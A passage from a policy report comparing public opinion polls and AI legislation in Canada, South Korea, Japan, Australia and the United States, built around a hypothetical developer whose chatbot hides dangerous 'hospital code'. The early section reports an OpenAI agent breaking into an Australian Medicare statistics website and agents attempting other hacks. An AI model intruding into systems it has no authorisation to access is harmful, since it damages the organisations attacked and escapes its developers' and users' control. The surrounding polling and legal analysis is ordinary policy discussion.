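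Campaigners rely more on the danger of waiting for harm to happen. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, an August 2025 press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports a survey of experts about criminals using advanced AI for attacks or biological weapons. The experts judged that this could kill 200 to 1,000 Australians a year or do A$2 billion to A$20 billion of damage, and 42% expected worse. These figures are estimates, and campaigners published them to support a law. If the danger is anywhere near that large, it would be much better to find the fault before an attack than to rely on a law that punishes the company afterwards.

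### The breach of a Medicare website

In September 2026 the Australian government confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Agents had tried to hack other sites too, according to *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (Zorz, 2026). Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, called the breach "extremely concerning" (radio station 2GB, *'Extremely concerning'*, 2026).

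The dropped guardrails might not have prevented the break-in. They would have required tests before a company put a system on the market, but this break-in, like several others that year, may have happened during a test. The proposed duty to report the training of very powerful models could have given officials some warning if it applied to companies training them abroad.

A month later the Australian Signals Directorate called AI an "unprecedented" threat because foreign governments and criminals were using it to find weaknesses faster. *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the defence minister, Richard Marles, urged people to update their computers and "harden their systems". *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, from the directorate's cybersecurity centre (ACSC), also advises organisations on AI that acts against its users'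 or developers' intentions. The advice is sensible, but it leaves protection to the possible victims rather than the developers.

The SARA and Talbot Mills surveys found that most Australians already preferred strict AI rules before AI broke into one of their government's websites. The surveys all took place before the government confirmed the breach, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

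## Canada, Japan and South Korea: opinion and law

Canada's general AI bill lapsed in January 2025, eleven days after South Korea's parliament passed its own. Japan passed an AI law that May, which contains no penalties. Canadian pollsters have asked about regulation in some detail, while the most useful evidence on South Korean and Japanese opinion comes from international surveys.

### What Canadians told pollsters

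The most quoted Canadian result is in Leger's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where 85% said governments should regulate AI tools. A few months later, 60% supported independent oversight of chatbots, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians’ Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026). The Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) reports that 68% chose heavy regulation even though the poll mentioned a drawback.

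| Survey | Who and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leger | 1,518 adults, 22–25 August 2025 | Should governments regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use? | 85% yes, 8% no |
| Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy | 1,454 people, 28 November–7 December 2025 | Independent oversight of AI chatbots | 60% support |
| Angus Reid Institute | 1,680 or 1,803 adults, 7–11 May 2026 | Must governments "heavily regulate AI and tech companies, even if it slows development", or leave companies to self-regulate? | 68% regulate, 16% self-regulate |

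The Angus Reid Institute reports different sample sizes in its charts and its method note, but either is large enough for a national result. The institute and Leger both used online panels.

Neither Leger nor the Angus Reid Institute asked about testing before release. Leger's question also mentioned two worthy aims of regulation, ethics and safety, but no drawbacks. In the same poll, 83% agreed that companies need to do more to regulate the proper use of AI. At least 68% of the sample (85 + 83 − 100) wanted both government rules and more action from companies, so many of those who supported regulation might be content for Tern's own engineers to carry out legally required tests of its chatbot.

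People who had used AI were more likely than others to want regulation (88% compared with 81%), but less likely to want it "strongly" (54% compared with 62%). In Britain and Australia, too, many people who use AI want rules for it.

Leger also asked who should be responsible when an AI tool causes harm, and 57% said the AI company. The report's summary says that AI users were more likely to blame the government, at 22%, but its table shows that 11% of them blamed the government and 22% blamed the person using the tool.

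The Angus Reid Institute's question was more demanding, but it had no moderate option. People who wanted light rules had to choose between heavy regulation and none, and may have picked the one that sounded less reckless. Answers differed widely by party, with 84% of 2025 Liberal voters choosing heavy regulation, compared with 52% of Conservative voters. In Britain, left and right were only six points apart on whether laws would make them more comfortable with AI, though that was a much milder question.

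The institute also found that 74% thought no government was truly equipped to regulate AI quickly enough. At least 42% (68 + 74 − 100) therefore wanted heavy regulation but doubted that any government could keep up. Requiring approval before release would help the regulator keep up, because Tern would have to wait for its decision. That wait could be long if the regulator had too few testers, and the poll doesn't show how many Canadians would accept it.

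### Independent oversight

Of the three results, the one for independent oversight comes closest to measuring support for outside checks. But the survey was about protecting young people, and the centre doesn't describe what the overseer would do. The phrase could equally mean a body that handles parents' complaints or one that tests models.

Support for specific safeguards, such as age checks and limits on data collection, ranged from 74% to 80%. Independent oversight had less support, perhaps because it is harder to picture.

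The centre wants companies to assess risks before deployment and submit to independent audits, under a commission with legal powers. It presents the survey as a democratic mandate for compulsory rules. The 69% who wanted stricter rules on how chatbots interact with young people support compulsory rules in general terms, but the audits and the commission are the centre's proposals.

Canadians have the most confidence in universities and research bodies, according to KPMG's (2025) summary of the Canadian results from its 47-country study with the University of Melbourne. Universities could therefore be a reasonable choice if the Canadian government wanted outside testers.

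The Canadian government has commissioned its own research since at least 2021, when Nanos Research delivered *Views of Canadians on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That poll predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to opinion on today's models. The industry department (ISED) later received more than 11,300 responses to a consultation on its AI strategy. *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (ISED, 2026) lists transparent governance among the main themes. Because respondents chose to take part, the consultation shows which arguments people made but can't be used to estimate how many Canadians agree with them.

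### The bill that died

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which Justin Trudeau's government introduced in June 2022. The Act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems too, including a duty to assess risks and test safeguards before release.

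Tern would have done this testing itself. But if the minister had reasonable grounds to think a company had broken the rules, the minister could have ordered it to hire an independent auditor. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop offering a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The largest fines would have been C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

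An AI and data commissioner would have helped to enforce the bill, but as an official in the department that also promotes the AI industry, not as an independent regulator. Critics wanted the commissioner to be independent of the minister. They also complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing the bill and had left too much of it, including the meaning of "high-impact", to be decided later.

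A House of Commons committee was still studying the bill on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament suspended. The suspension ended all unfinished government bills, including this one.

His successor, Mark Carney, could have revived the AI part but didn't. Evan Solomon, Carney's AI minister, said he would put less emphasis on regulation, according to the radio station CKOM's report on the Leger poll and its 85% result.

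### Canada's policy in 2026

Carney launched a national AI strategy on 4 June 2026, two days after the Angus Reid Institute published its poll. *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, advises businesses to expect rules on particular risks instead of a single broad AI law.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, and argues that people won't adopt technology they consider dangerous. It mentions that Canadians are evenly split on whether AI is good (34%) or harmful (36%) for society, the same figures Leger found in August 2025. The passage leaves out Leger's finding that 85% wanted government regulation.

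The strategy gives C$50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly for "transparent evaluations of AI models". When the institute opened in November 2024, Hemmadi's *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* described it as a body that would test models and study risks. The institute itself puts more emphasis on research. It funds outside experts, takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes and advises developers. Like the British and Australian institutes, it lists no power to demand a model or stop a launch.

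The government also plans a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" programme to help people recognise trustworthy products. The strategy doesn't specify who would do the checking, and it announces no requirement to get a certificate. Tern might want a certificate for its chatbot if Canadian customers cared about it, but could launch without a certificate if the tests seemed likely to expose the hospital code.

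A stronger proposal, Bill C-34, followed within a week, on 10 June. It would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, quotes one advocate who thinks the bill's effectiveness will depend on the details, and a computer scientist who wants more done about chatbots that flatter their users. The duty to act responsibly might lead a careful company to test more, but it isn't the same as a requirement to allow independent testing.

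Solomon has also promised a "regulator with teeth", the Canadian Digital Safety Commission. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* that it would oversee private-sector privacy and carry out a new social media law. If Parliament agrees, it could issue binding orders and fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue. Solomon spoke of "billions of dollars in fines", but only the largest companies could face them, since a 3% fine reaches C$2 billion only when revenue is about C$67 billion. The commission could become a powerful regulator of what companies do with AI, but McLauchlan does not describe checking models before release as one of its tasks.

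Canada has called for stronger AI oversight internationally than it has legislated at home. In September 2026, it was one of 20 countries that called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). By December, AI minister Solomon was saying that a global AI safety board was urgently needed (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

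Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (2026) includes a blunt reply to the question of how well the industry's voluntary standards work: "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". A mass shooting took place in that British Columbia town in February 2026, months after OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account without telling the police. A test before release could not have fixed this, because the problem was what the company did with a warning about one user. This helps explain why Canadian ministers have concentrated on how companies behave once a chatbot is in use.

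### South Korean opinion

In the 11-country academic survey on generative AI, around 60% of South Koreans supported a new independent authority to regulate the technology. This was the lowest level in the survey, about the same as in Italy. The question is the closest one to independent testing asked in South Korea, though it didn't mention checks before release.

South Koreans are also unusually relaxed about AI. In Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, only 16% were more concerned than excited about it. People who aren't worried may see less need for a new authority, though most of them still wanted one.

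In a February 2026 poll by the South Korean firm Hankook Research, 73% of people in their twenties believed they could recognise AI-generated images, but people of all ages had trouble when they tried. This is a good argument for labelling such images, as South Korean law now requires, but it has little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It is meant to help the industry as well as control it. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) translates one chapter's title as a system for promoting "sound development" of AI and creating a "foundation for trust".

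Its strictest safety duties apply to very large models. Under the implementing decree, a model is covered only if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of wide and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

Tern's model is only just over the EU threshold, and would have needed more than nine times as much computing to reach the Korean one. Tern would have to tell users that they were dealing with AI and label the chatbot's output, but the safety duties would not require it to look for the hospital code.

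When the law took effect, officials said no model yet met all the conditions. Some of the strongest models of late 2026 have probably passed the computing threshold, but developers seldom publish the figures.

A developer whose model qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for handling safety incidents. The developer does this work itself and sends the results to the science minister. The law gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, a legal basis for its research and evaluation, but developers don't need its approval before launching a model.

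Companies have separate duties for high-impact AI, such as systems used in hiring, lending or medical care. They must manage the risks, keep records and make sure that people supervise the systems. The law comes closest to independent testing before release by requiring companies to try to get outside certification in advance. A company that makes an honest attempt and fails can still launch.

If the minister suspects a breach, officials can demand documents, inspect the company and order it to stop or correct the violation. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. The European Commission could fine the same company 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Korean fine is trivial for a large developer, and the order and bad publicity would matter much more.

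The government will not impose that fine before 22 January 2027, because it promised a grace period of at least a year. It also said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. A week before the law took effect, the Korean blogger brandonai (2026) warned companies in *2026년 한국 인공지능 기본법의 심층 분석 및 EU AI Act와의 비교법적 고찰* that they would have no excuse for being unprepared once the grace period ended.

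The grace period is reasonable for small companies, which need time to learn unfamiliar rules. It is harder to justify for the developers of the largest models, who have plenty of lawyers and already assess risks under EU rules.

The government sets out its wider priorities in 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI strategy council's action plan for 2026 to 2028. The plan aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. One of its twelve strategic areas is "AI regulatory innovation", and none has safety in its title, although the plan may cover safety under other headings.

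### Japanese opinion

The AlgoSoc survey of April 2025 came closest to asking Japanese people about official checks on AI. In Japan, as in the other five countries surveyed, people wanted the government to decide when AI is safe, though AlgoSoc gave no percentages and didn't ask who should do the testing.

Japanese officials used a different survey to make the case for an AI law, an earlier study by KPMG and the University of Queensland. In that survey, conducted in 2022, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules and laws were enough to make AI safe to use. The other 87% can't all have wanted new laws, since some will have had no opinion and others may have thought that no law could make AI safe.

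People who distrust AI may also expect little from the authorities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys in more than 30 countries, found that people in Southeast Asia trusted their governments most to regulate AI. North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical, which fits the doubts the Angus Reid Institute found in Canada. The Southeast Asian result does not cover Japan and South Korea, which are in East Asia.

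### Japan's law of cooperation

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. The law sets up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national plan for AI. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with government measures but face no fine for refusing.

The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies advice or guidance. It can also name a company publicly. Suppose a criminal uses Tern's chatbot to attack a hospital in Osaka. Officials could ask Tern how it happened, advise it to fix the fault and tell the public if it did nothing. They could not use this law to make Tern test the chatbot before launch or take it offline afterwards. Under laws that aren't specific to AI, the criminal could still go to prison and Tern might have to pay compensation.

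Ministers chose this approach partly because Japan was slow to take up AI. According to a 2025 government white paper, about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. The government wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in, and feared that strict rules would hold it back further.

The Canadian strategy also starts from low adoption and stresses the need for trust. Japan's 13% figure gives some support to Noetel's argument that stricter rules could increase the use of AI in Australia. But many Japanese people may stay away from AI because they see no need for it, which a testing law wouldn't change.

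Reputation can be a strong incentive for a company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries, because customers may drop a supplier that officials have criticised. The incentive is weaker for a foreign developer with few Japanese customers, and it works only after somebody has noticed a problem.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in February 2024, has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to adversarial testing, which help companies find problems earlier. It isn't a regulator and can't order developers to follow them.

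### Is the law stricter where people want more?

South Korea has the strictest law of the three, but there is no sign that its public wants one most.

| | Canada | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | None | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI promotion law, in force since 2025 |
| Duty to assess the largest models | None | Yes, by the developer | None |
| Required approval before release for general-purpose models | None | None | None |
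| Largest fine under the general AI law | No such law | 30 million won, after the grace period | None |
| Closest survey question | Independent oversight of chatbots: 60% support | Independent authority for generative AI: about 60% support | Government should decide when AI is safe: favoured, no percentage given |

The Canadian and South Korean figures are almost the same, but they don't establish that demand is equal. The surveys were done at different times, and one was about protecting young people while the other was largely about jobs. Pew asked the same questions in all three countries, but they were about feelings towards AI and trust in regulators, not testing.

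Even perfect polls would not settle whether public opinion influences the law in these three countries. Three countries can be ranked in only six orders, so a ranking by public demand for regulation would match a ranking by strictness of law one time in six even if opinion had no influence.

Other differences could also explain the laws. South Korea and Japan both hope to build strong AI industries, but South Korea chose legal duties while Japan chose cooperation. Canada depends heavily on trade with the United States, whose government opposes AI regulation. With three countries and at least that many possible causes, nobody can separate the effect of public opinion from the rest.

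Laws can also affect opinion. Once a country has an AI law, people may feel that the problem is being dealt with and tell pollsters they see less need for a new authority. Low demand for one in South Korea could therefore be partly a result of its law. The 11-country survey is little help in testing this because its fieldwork was in 2024 or 2025, before the law took effect, though some respondents may have heard that it was coming.

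Canada came close to having the strictest AI law of the three countries. If Trudeau had stayed in office long enough to pass Bill C-27, the minister could have ordered independent audits, and the largest fines would have been hundreds of times higher than South Korea's maximum. This would have happened without any change in what Canadians wanted.

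## Other countries compared with the United States

American views on AI regulation are well within the European range. When YouGov asked the same question in several countries in 2025, a larger share of Americans than of Germans or Romanians preferred regulation to free development, though the share was smaller than in Britain or Australia. American polls on testing have found very large majorities in favour, but some offered no "don't know" option, which makes support look higher than in polls that did.

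### One question in many countries

YouGov's respondents chose between two statements on whether it is more important for governments to have effective regulations, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or for new technology such as AI to develop freely, "even if this means that the industry is less regulated".

In the seven EU countries where YouGov asked this, 55% to 73% of respondents chose regulation and 11% to 20% chose free development. English, Posthofen and colleagues at YouGov compared some of these results with those from English-speaking countries. The last two columns of the table are derived from their figures.

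| Country | Regulation | Free development | Chose neither | Regulation, as a share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 14% | 88% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% | 82% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 15% | 84% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% | 76% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 25% | 73% |

The last column is the share who chose regulation divided by the share who chose either statement. For Britain this is 78 / (78 + 8), or about 91%, and for the United States it is 71 / (71 + 14), or about 84%.

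Leaving out the undecided makes the countries look more alike. The gap between Britain and Romania falls from 23 points to 17, so about a quarter of it was due to more Romanians being undecided. The United States also moves ahead of Spain. Britain is still seven points ahead of the United States, because the two countries had almost the same share of undecided respondents.

The first column shows how many voters already support regulation, and the last shows how one-sided opinion is among people who have a view. Even if all the undecided had chosen free development, regulation would have kept its majority in every country, though by only 55% to 45% in Romania.

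The British lead over the United States is probably real. If YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in Britain and 1,000 in the United States, sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three or four points. The panels could differ in other ways, but the same firm asked the same question in the same language.

The word "effective" biased the question toward the first statement, since hardly anyone wants ineffective regulations. Like Eurobarometer's question, it was about regulation in general, not testing.

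People's feelings about AI did not reliably predict their answers. Spaniards and Romanians had the most favourable views of AI in YouGov's study, but Spain ranked near the top of the table and Romania at the bottom.

### Rules that might annoy Washington

YouGov also asked people outside the United States whether their country, or the EU, should enforce its rules on large technology companies even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, which worries some of their governments, or take a softer approach to improve relations with him. In Britain, 75% chose enforcement and 9% the softer approach. The result was 74% to 11% in Australia, 66% to 15% in Canada and 64% to 11% in Germany, but only 43% to 29% in Romania.

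British support was only three points lower than on the question about slower development. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, fears that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passes a testing law. On this evidence, few voters would object to a dispute with the US government in itself. But English and colleagues point out that Trump's unpopularity probably affected the answers. Some people may have seen annoying him as a benefit. YouGov also mentioned only bad relations, not losing an AI tool that respondents used at work.

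### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% did and 32% didn't. The median is the middle country's result when the 25 are ranked, so each country counts equally regardless of population.

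Americans were more doubtful. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not. Almost as many trusted the EU (43%), while 40% did not. Republicans and people who lean Republican were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States (54% compared with 36%).

| Who would regulate AI | Median who trust them | Median who do not |
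|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| The EU | 53% | 34% |
| The United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

These results matter to smaller countries that might accept another government's tests instead of running their own. Majorities in Australia and Canada trusted the EU to regulate AI. Trust in the United States was much more divided by politics. Among Australians, 53% of those on the right trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 15% of those on the left. If an Australian government relied on American tests, it might save companies money, but many voters would doubt the results. In South Korea, however, at least half of people trusted the United States.

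About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with about four in ten Greeks and Italians. Italians' doubts about the EU may partly explain why only around 60% of them wanted a new independent authority for generative AI in the 11-country academic survey, though they might trust a national body more.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that more people trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trust the United States or China to do so. This is an obstacle for American companies that want other countries to accept American safety checks, and better tests alone may not remove it.

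Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed and below the average of 54%, according to dev.ua's article *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, which reports on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. This figure does not show a fall from the earlier 44%, which measured trust in the country rather than its government. Someone who dislikes the president might still think well of American regulators and courts.

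A larger American survey by Pew in 2026 found that 67% of 5,119 adults did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute's British poll also found that more people distrusted the government than companies. Large majorities in both countries still support official powers over AI.

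### How people feel about AI

People in English-speaking countries are unusually pessimistic about AI. In Mandate's 2026 survey of nine countries, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Social Europe suggests that Americans have seen more of AI's downsides. Some 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, while the share in European countries was between a third and a half as large.

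The article argues that British and American voters want to restrain a technology they consider harmful, while continental Europeans want guardrails around one they haven't made up their minds about. That would explain why regulation was more popular in Britain and the United States than in Germany or Romania, but not why Spaniards, who like AI, want it regulated slightly more than Americans do. The article doesn't give percentages for how many people support regulation, so the difference in motives is its interpretation.

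In 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 32 countries for its AI Monitor. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products made 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and excited 29%, compared with an average of 51%. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as anxious countries.

The question closest to regulation in the Ipsos article is whether products and services should have to disclose that they use AI. An average of 80% across the 32 countries agreed, as did 85% in Britain. Disclosure is much easier for a company than testing. Tern could comply with a disclosure rule by adding one line of text to its chatbot's screen.

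The University of Melbourne and KPMG ran the survey that covered the most countries, with more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of those surveyed, 70% said AI needed regulation, and 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. If everyone answered both questions, at least 13% (70 + 43 − 100) held both views, so a government can't count all of the 70% as supporters of a new law.

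### Independent review before release

None of these international surveys asked about pre-release testing, so the only way to compare countries on that subject is to use separate polls. The closest American result comes from the polling firm Verasight, which surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment (53% strongly). The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

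The review question is clearer than most. It specifies who would do the checking and when, and that it would be compulsory, but not whether a bad review could stop the launch. Verasight funded its own poll, so no campaign group chose the questions. It recruits some panel members by random address and random text message, and others through online advertising.

The result is higher than the 82% of Britons who supported mandatory AISI testing in January 2025, which may be partly because Verasight offered only four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". People with no opinion had to pick a side or skip the question. The four answers add up to 100% on publishing test results (54.8 + 34.4 + 7.9 + 2.9), and support and opposition also add up to 100% on independent review.

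If 10% of the American respondents had no real opinion and all of them chose support, 79% of respondents actually wanted independent review. If that 10% instead split evenly between support and opposition, 84% did. The British figure lies between 79% and 84%, so the American lead could be entirely due to the lack of a "don't know" option in the American survey.

The true share of undecided people may be higher than 10%. Verasight let people say they were unsure in some other questions. In one, 35% were not sure who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. In another, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a particular model. Those questions are harder, but the answers suggest that many of the same people would have chosen an unsure option in the question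 on review if they had been given one.

Another British poll shows an even larger gap with the United States. In YouGov's August 2026 survey, 42% of Britons ticked independent auditing before deployment on a list of options, less than half the American figure for much the same idea. The format of the questions must explain most of this gap, because the two countries are only seven points apart when they answer the same question.

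### Power to block a system

Verasight also found that 80% of Americans supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. This is lower than the 89% of Britons who wanted government or regulators to be able to halt AI tools found to cause harm, even though the American question had no "don't know" option to reduce support.

Two differences in wording may explain the gap. "Found to pose a risk" is a lower bar than "found to cause harm", since almost any product poses some risk. The American question also named only the federal government, while the British one included regulators. People who dislike their government might prefer regulators.

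Some of the American support seems rather soft. Only 49% said the government should generally have the final say in a dispute about safety, while 16% would leave it to the companies. So at least 31% of the sample (80 − 49) supported a power to block a risky system without saying that the government should usually have the final say, even though a government that can block Tern's chatbot over Tern's objections has the final say.

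### When slower development is not a drawback

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it and 5% gave no opinion. The university surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins.

Independent standards differ from independent testing. Tern's engineers could check their own chatbot against a standard someone else wrote and might still miss the hospital code.

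The drawback was also weaker than it looks, because most Americans would see slower development as a benefit. In another national poll held that week, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

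The same problem affects YouGov's international question and the Ada Lovelace Institute's question on whether AI should wait until it is "proved to be safe". A respondent who wants AI to slow down can choose regulation without giving anything up.

Quinnipiac asked Americans separately about staying ahead of China in AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% thought this was important, while 81% thought safety should come before innovation. At least half of the sample (69 + 81 − 100) agreed with both, but as the article notes, it is unclear which they would put first.

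### Voluntary or compulsory

Many polls on AI testing don't mention the option of making it voluntary for companies. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for action on the dangers of advanced AI, included that option in a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents preferred required government review to a voluntary arrangement by 65% to 22%, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

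That is about three-quarters of those who took a side. It is well below the 89% in Verasight's poll a week later, probably because respondents could choose a softer option instead of simply opposing review. The 22% may well want companies to let the government check their models without a law requiring it. British ministers also hold that view, and British pollsters could usefully ask about it in the same way.

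The institute also reports that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is popular with people who disagree widely about regulation, since Tern could build one and keep sole control of it.

The table sets the main American results beside the nearest foreign ones.

| Subject | United States | Nearest foreign result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks before release | 89% support independent review | Britain: 82% support mandatory AISI testing |
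| Safety first, even if AI slows | 86% support independent standards | Britain: 89% want AI to wait until proved safe |
| Power to stop a system | 80%, if found to pose a risk | Britain: 89%, if found to cause harm |
| Too little regulation | 68% say the government has done too little | Australia: 74% expect the government to do too little |

Support is higher in the United States in one row of the table and lower in three, always by nine points or less. Differences in wording and answer options could explain gaps of that size, so the table is not good evidence that Americans want testing much more or less than Britons or Australians do.

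### Democrats and Republicans

The 68% in the last row comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which surveyed 1,320 members of a probability panel in June and July 2026. Another 22% thought the government had done about the right amount, and 8% thought it had done too much. The Australian question had no middle option, which may be why its figure was higher. The American figure was 65% in the spring, and the three-point rise could easily be due to chance.

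Among Democrats, 80% said the government had done too little, compared with 58% of Republicans. Labow found the same 22-point gap on whether AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing. These gaps are smaller than the 32-point gap between Liberal and Conservative voters in Canada on heavy regulation, but much larger than the six-point gap between left- and right-leaning people in Britain on laws and comfort.

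Democrats and Republicans in the United States are closer when asked about the aims of AI regulation. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation. Republicans who share that aim may still be reluctant to say a Republican administration has done too little. If so, some of the party gap in the Annenberg survey reflects attitudes toward Trump, and the gap might shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

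Voters differed more by age than by party. Among those under 30, 66% put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

Fox News also asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, and respondents split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. The split is awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, because his proposed Manchester Compact depends on American agreement.

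### What Washington asks of companies

Federal policy on AI testing changed a good deal in 2026, but testing remained voluntary. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to develop a classified process for testing the abilities of advanced models. The order was "formally voluntary", but according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded by proposing mandatory third-party testing.

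In July, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to require testing before deployment and a way to shut down the most powerful systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The White House preferred to negotiate with the companies. One idea was a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could have more expertise than a government agency, but the companies it regulated might have more influence over it.

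On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Claims Journal reports that the accord took the place of new federal rules. The next day, Quinnipiac published its poll result showing 86% support for required standards.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when officials met the companies again. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to do:

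- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

Hiring an auditor is a real step towards independent testing, especially for Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, with its promise to use external evaluators. But the agreement sets no deadline for auditors to finish. If Tern had signed it, the company could hire an auditor on 31 December, launch its chatbot in March and learn about the hospital code from the audit in June. Even if the audit came first, Tern could legally launch anyway, because the pledges are voluntary.

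American officials can still put a lot of informal pressure on companies. When the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from the AISI, no statute required them to comply. A company that sells to the federal government, or needs its help with power supplies and export licences, has good reason to cooperate. But that influence depends on what the current president wants, and a company can't know in advance what standard its model must meet.

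### State laws

Some U.S. states have passed binding laws, but the best-known of these laws rely on disclosure. California's law on advanced AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess it, but they can comply by reporting that none did. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required annual audits by an outside firm.

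The California law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in South Korea's AI Basic Act, so Tern's model would again be too small to be covered. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

Other states are focusing on narrower problems. Colorado has passed a law to protect children who use chatbots, and ML Strategies considers it part of a wider trend towards state rules for particular uses of AI. Such rules may affect many more people than a law on the largest models, but they wouldn't require anyone to look for the hospital code.

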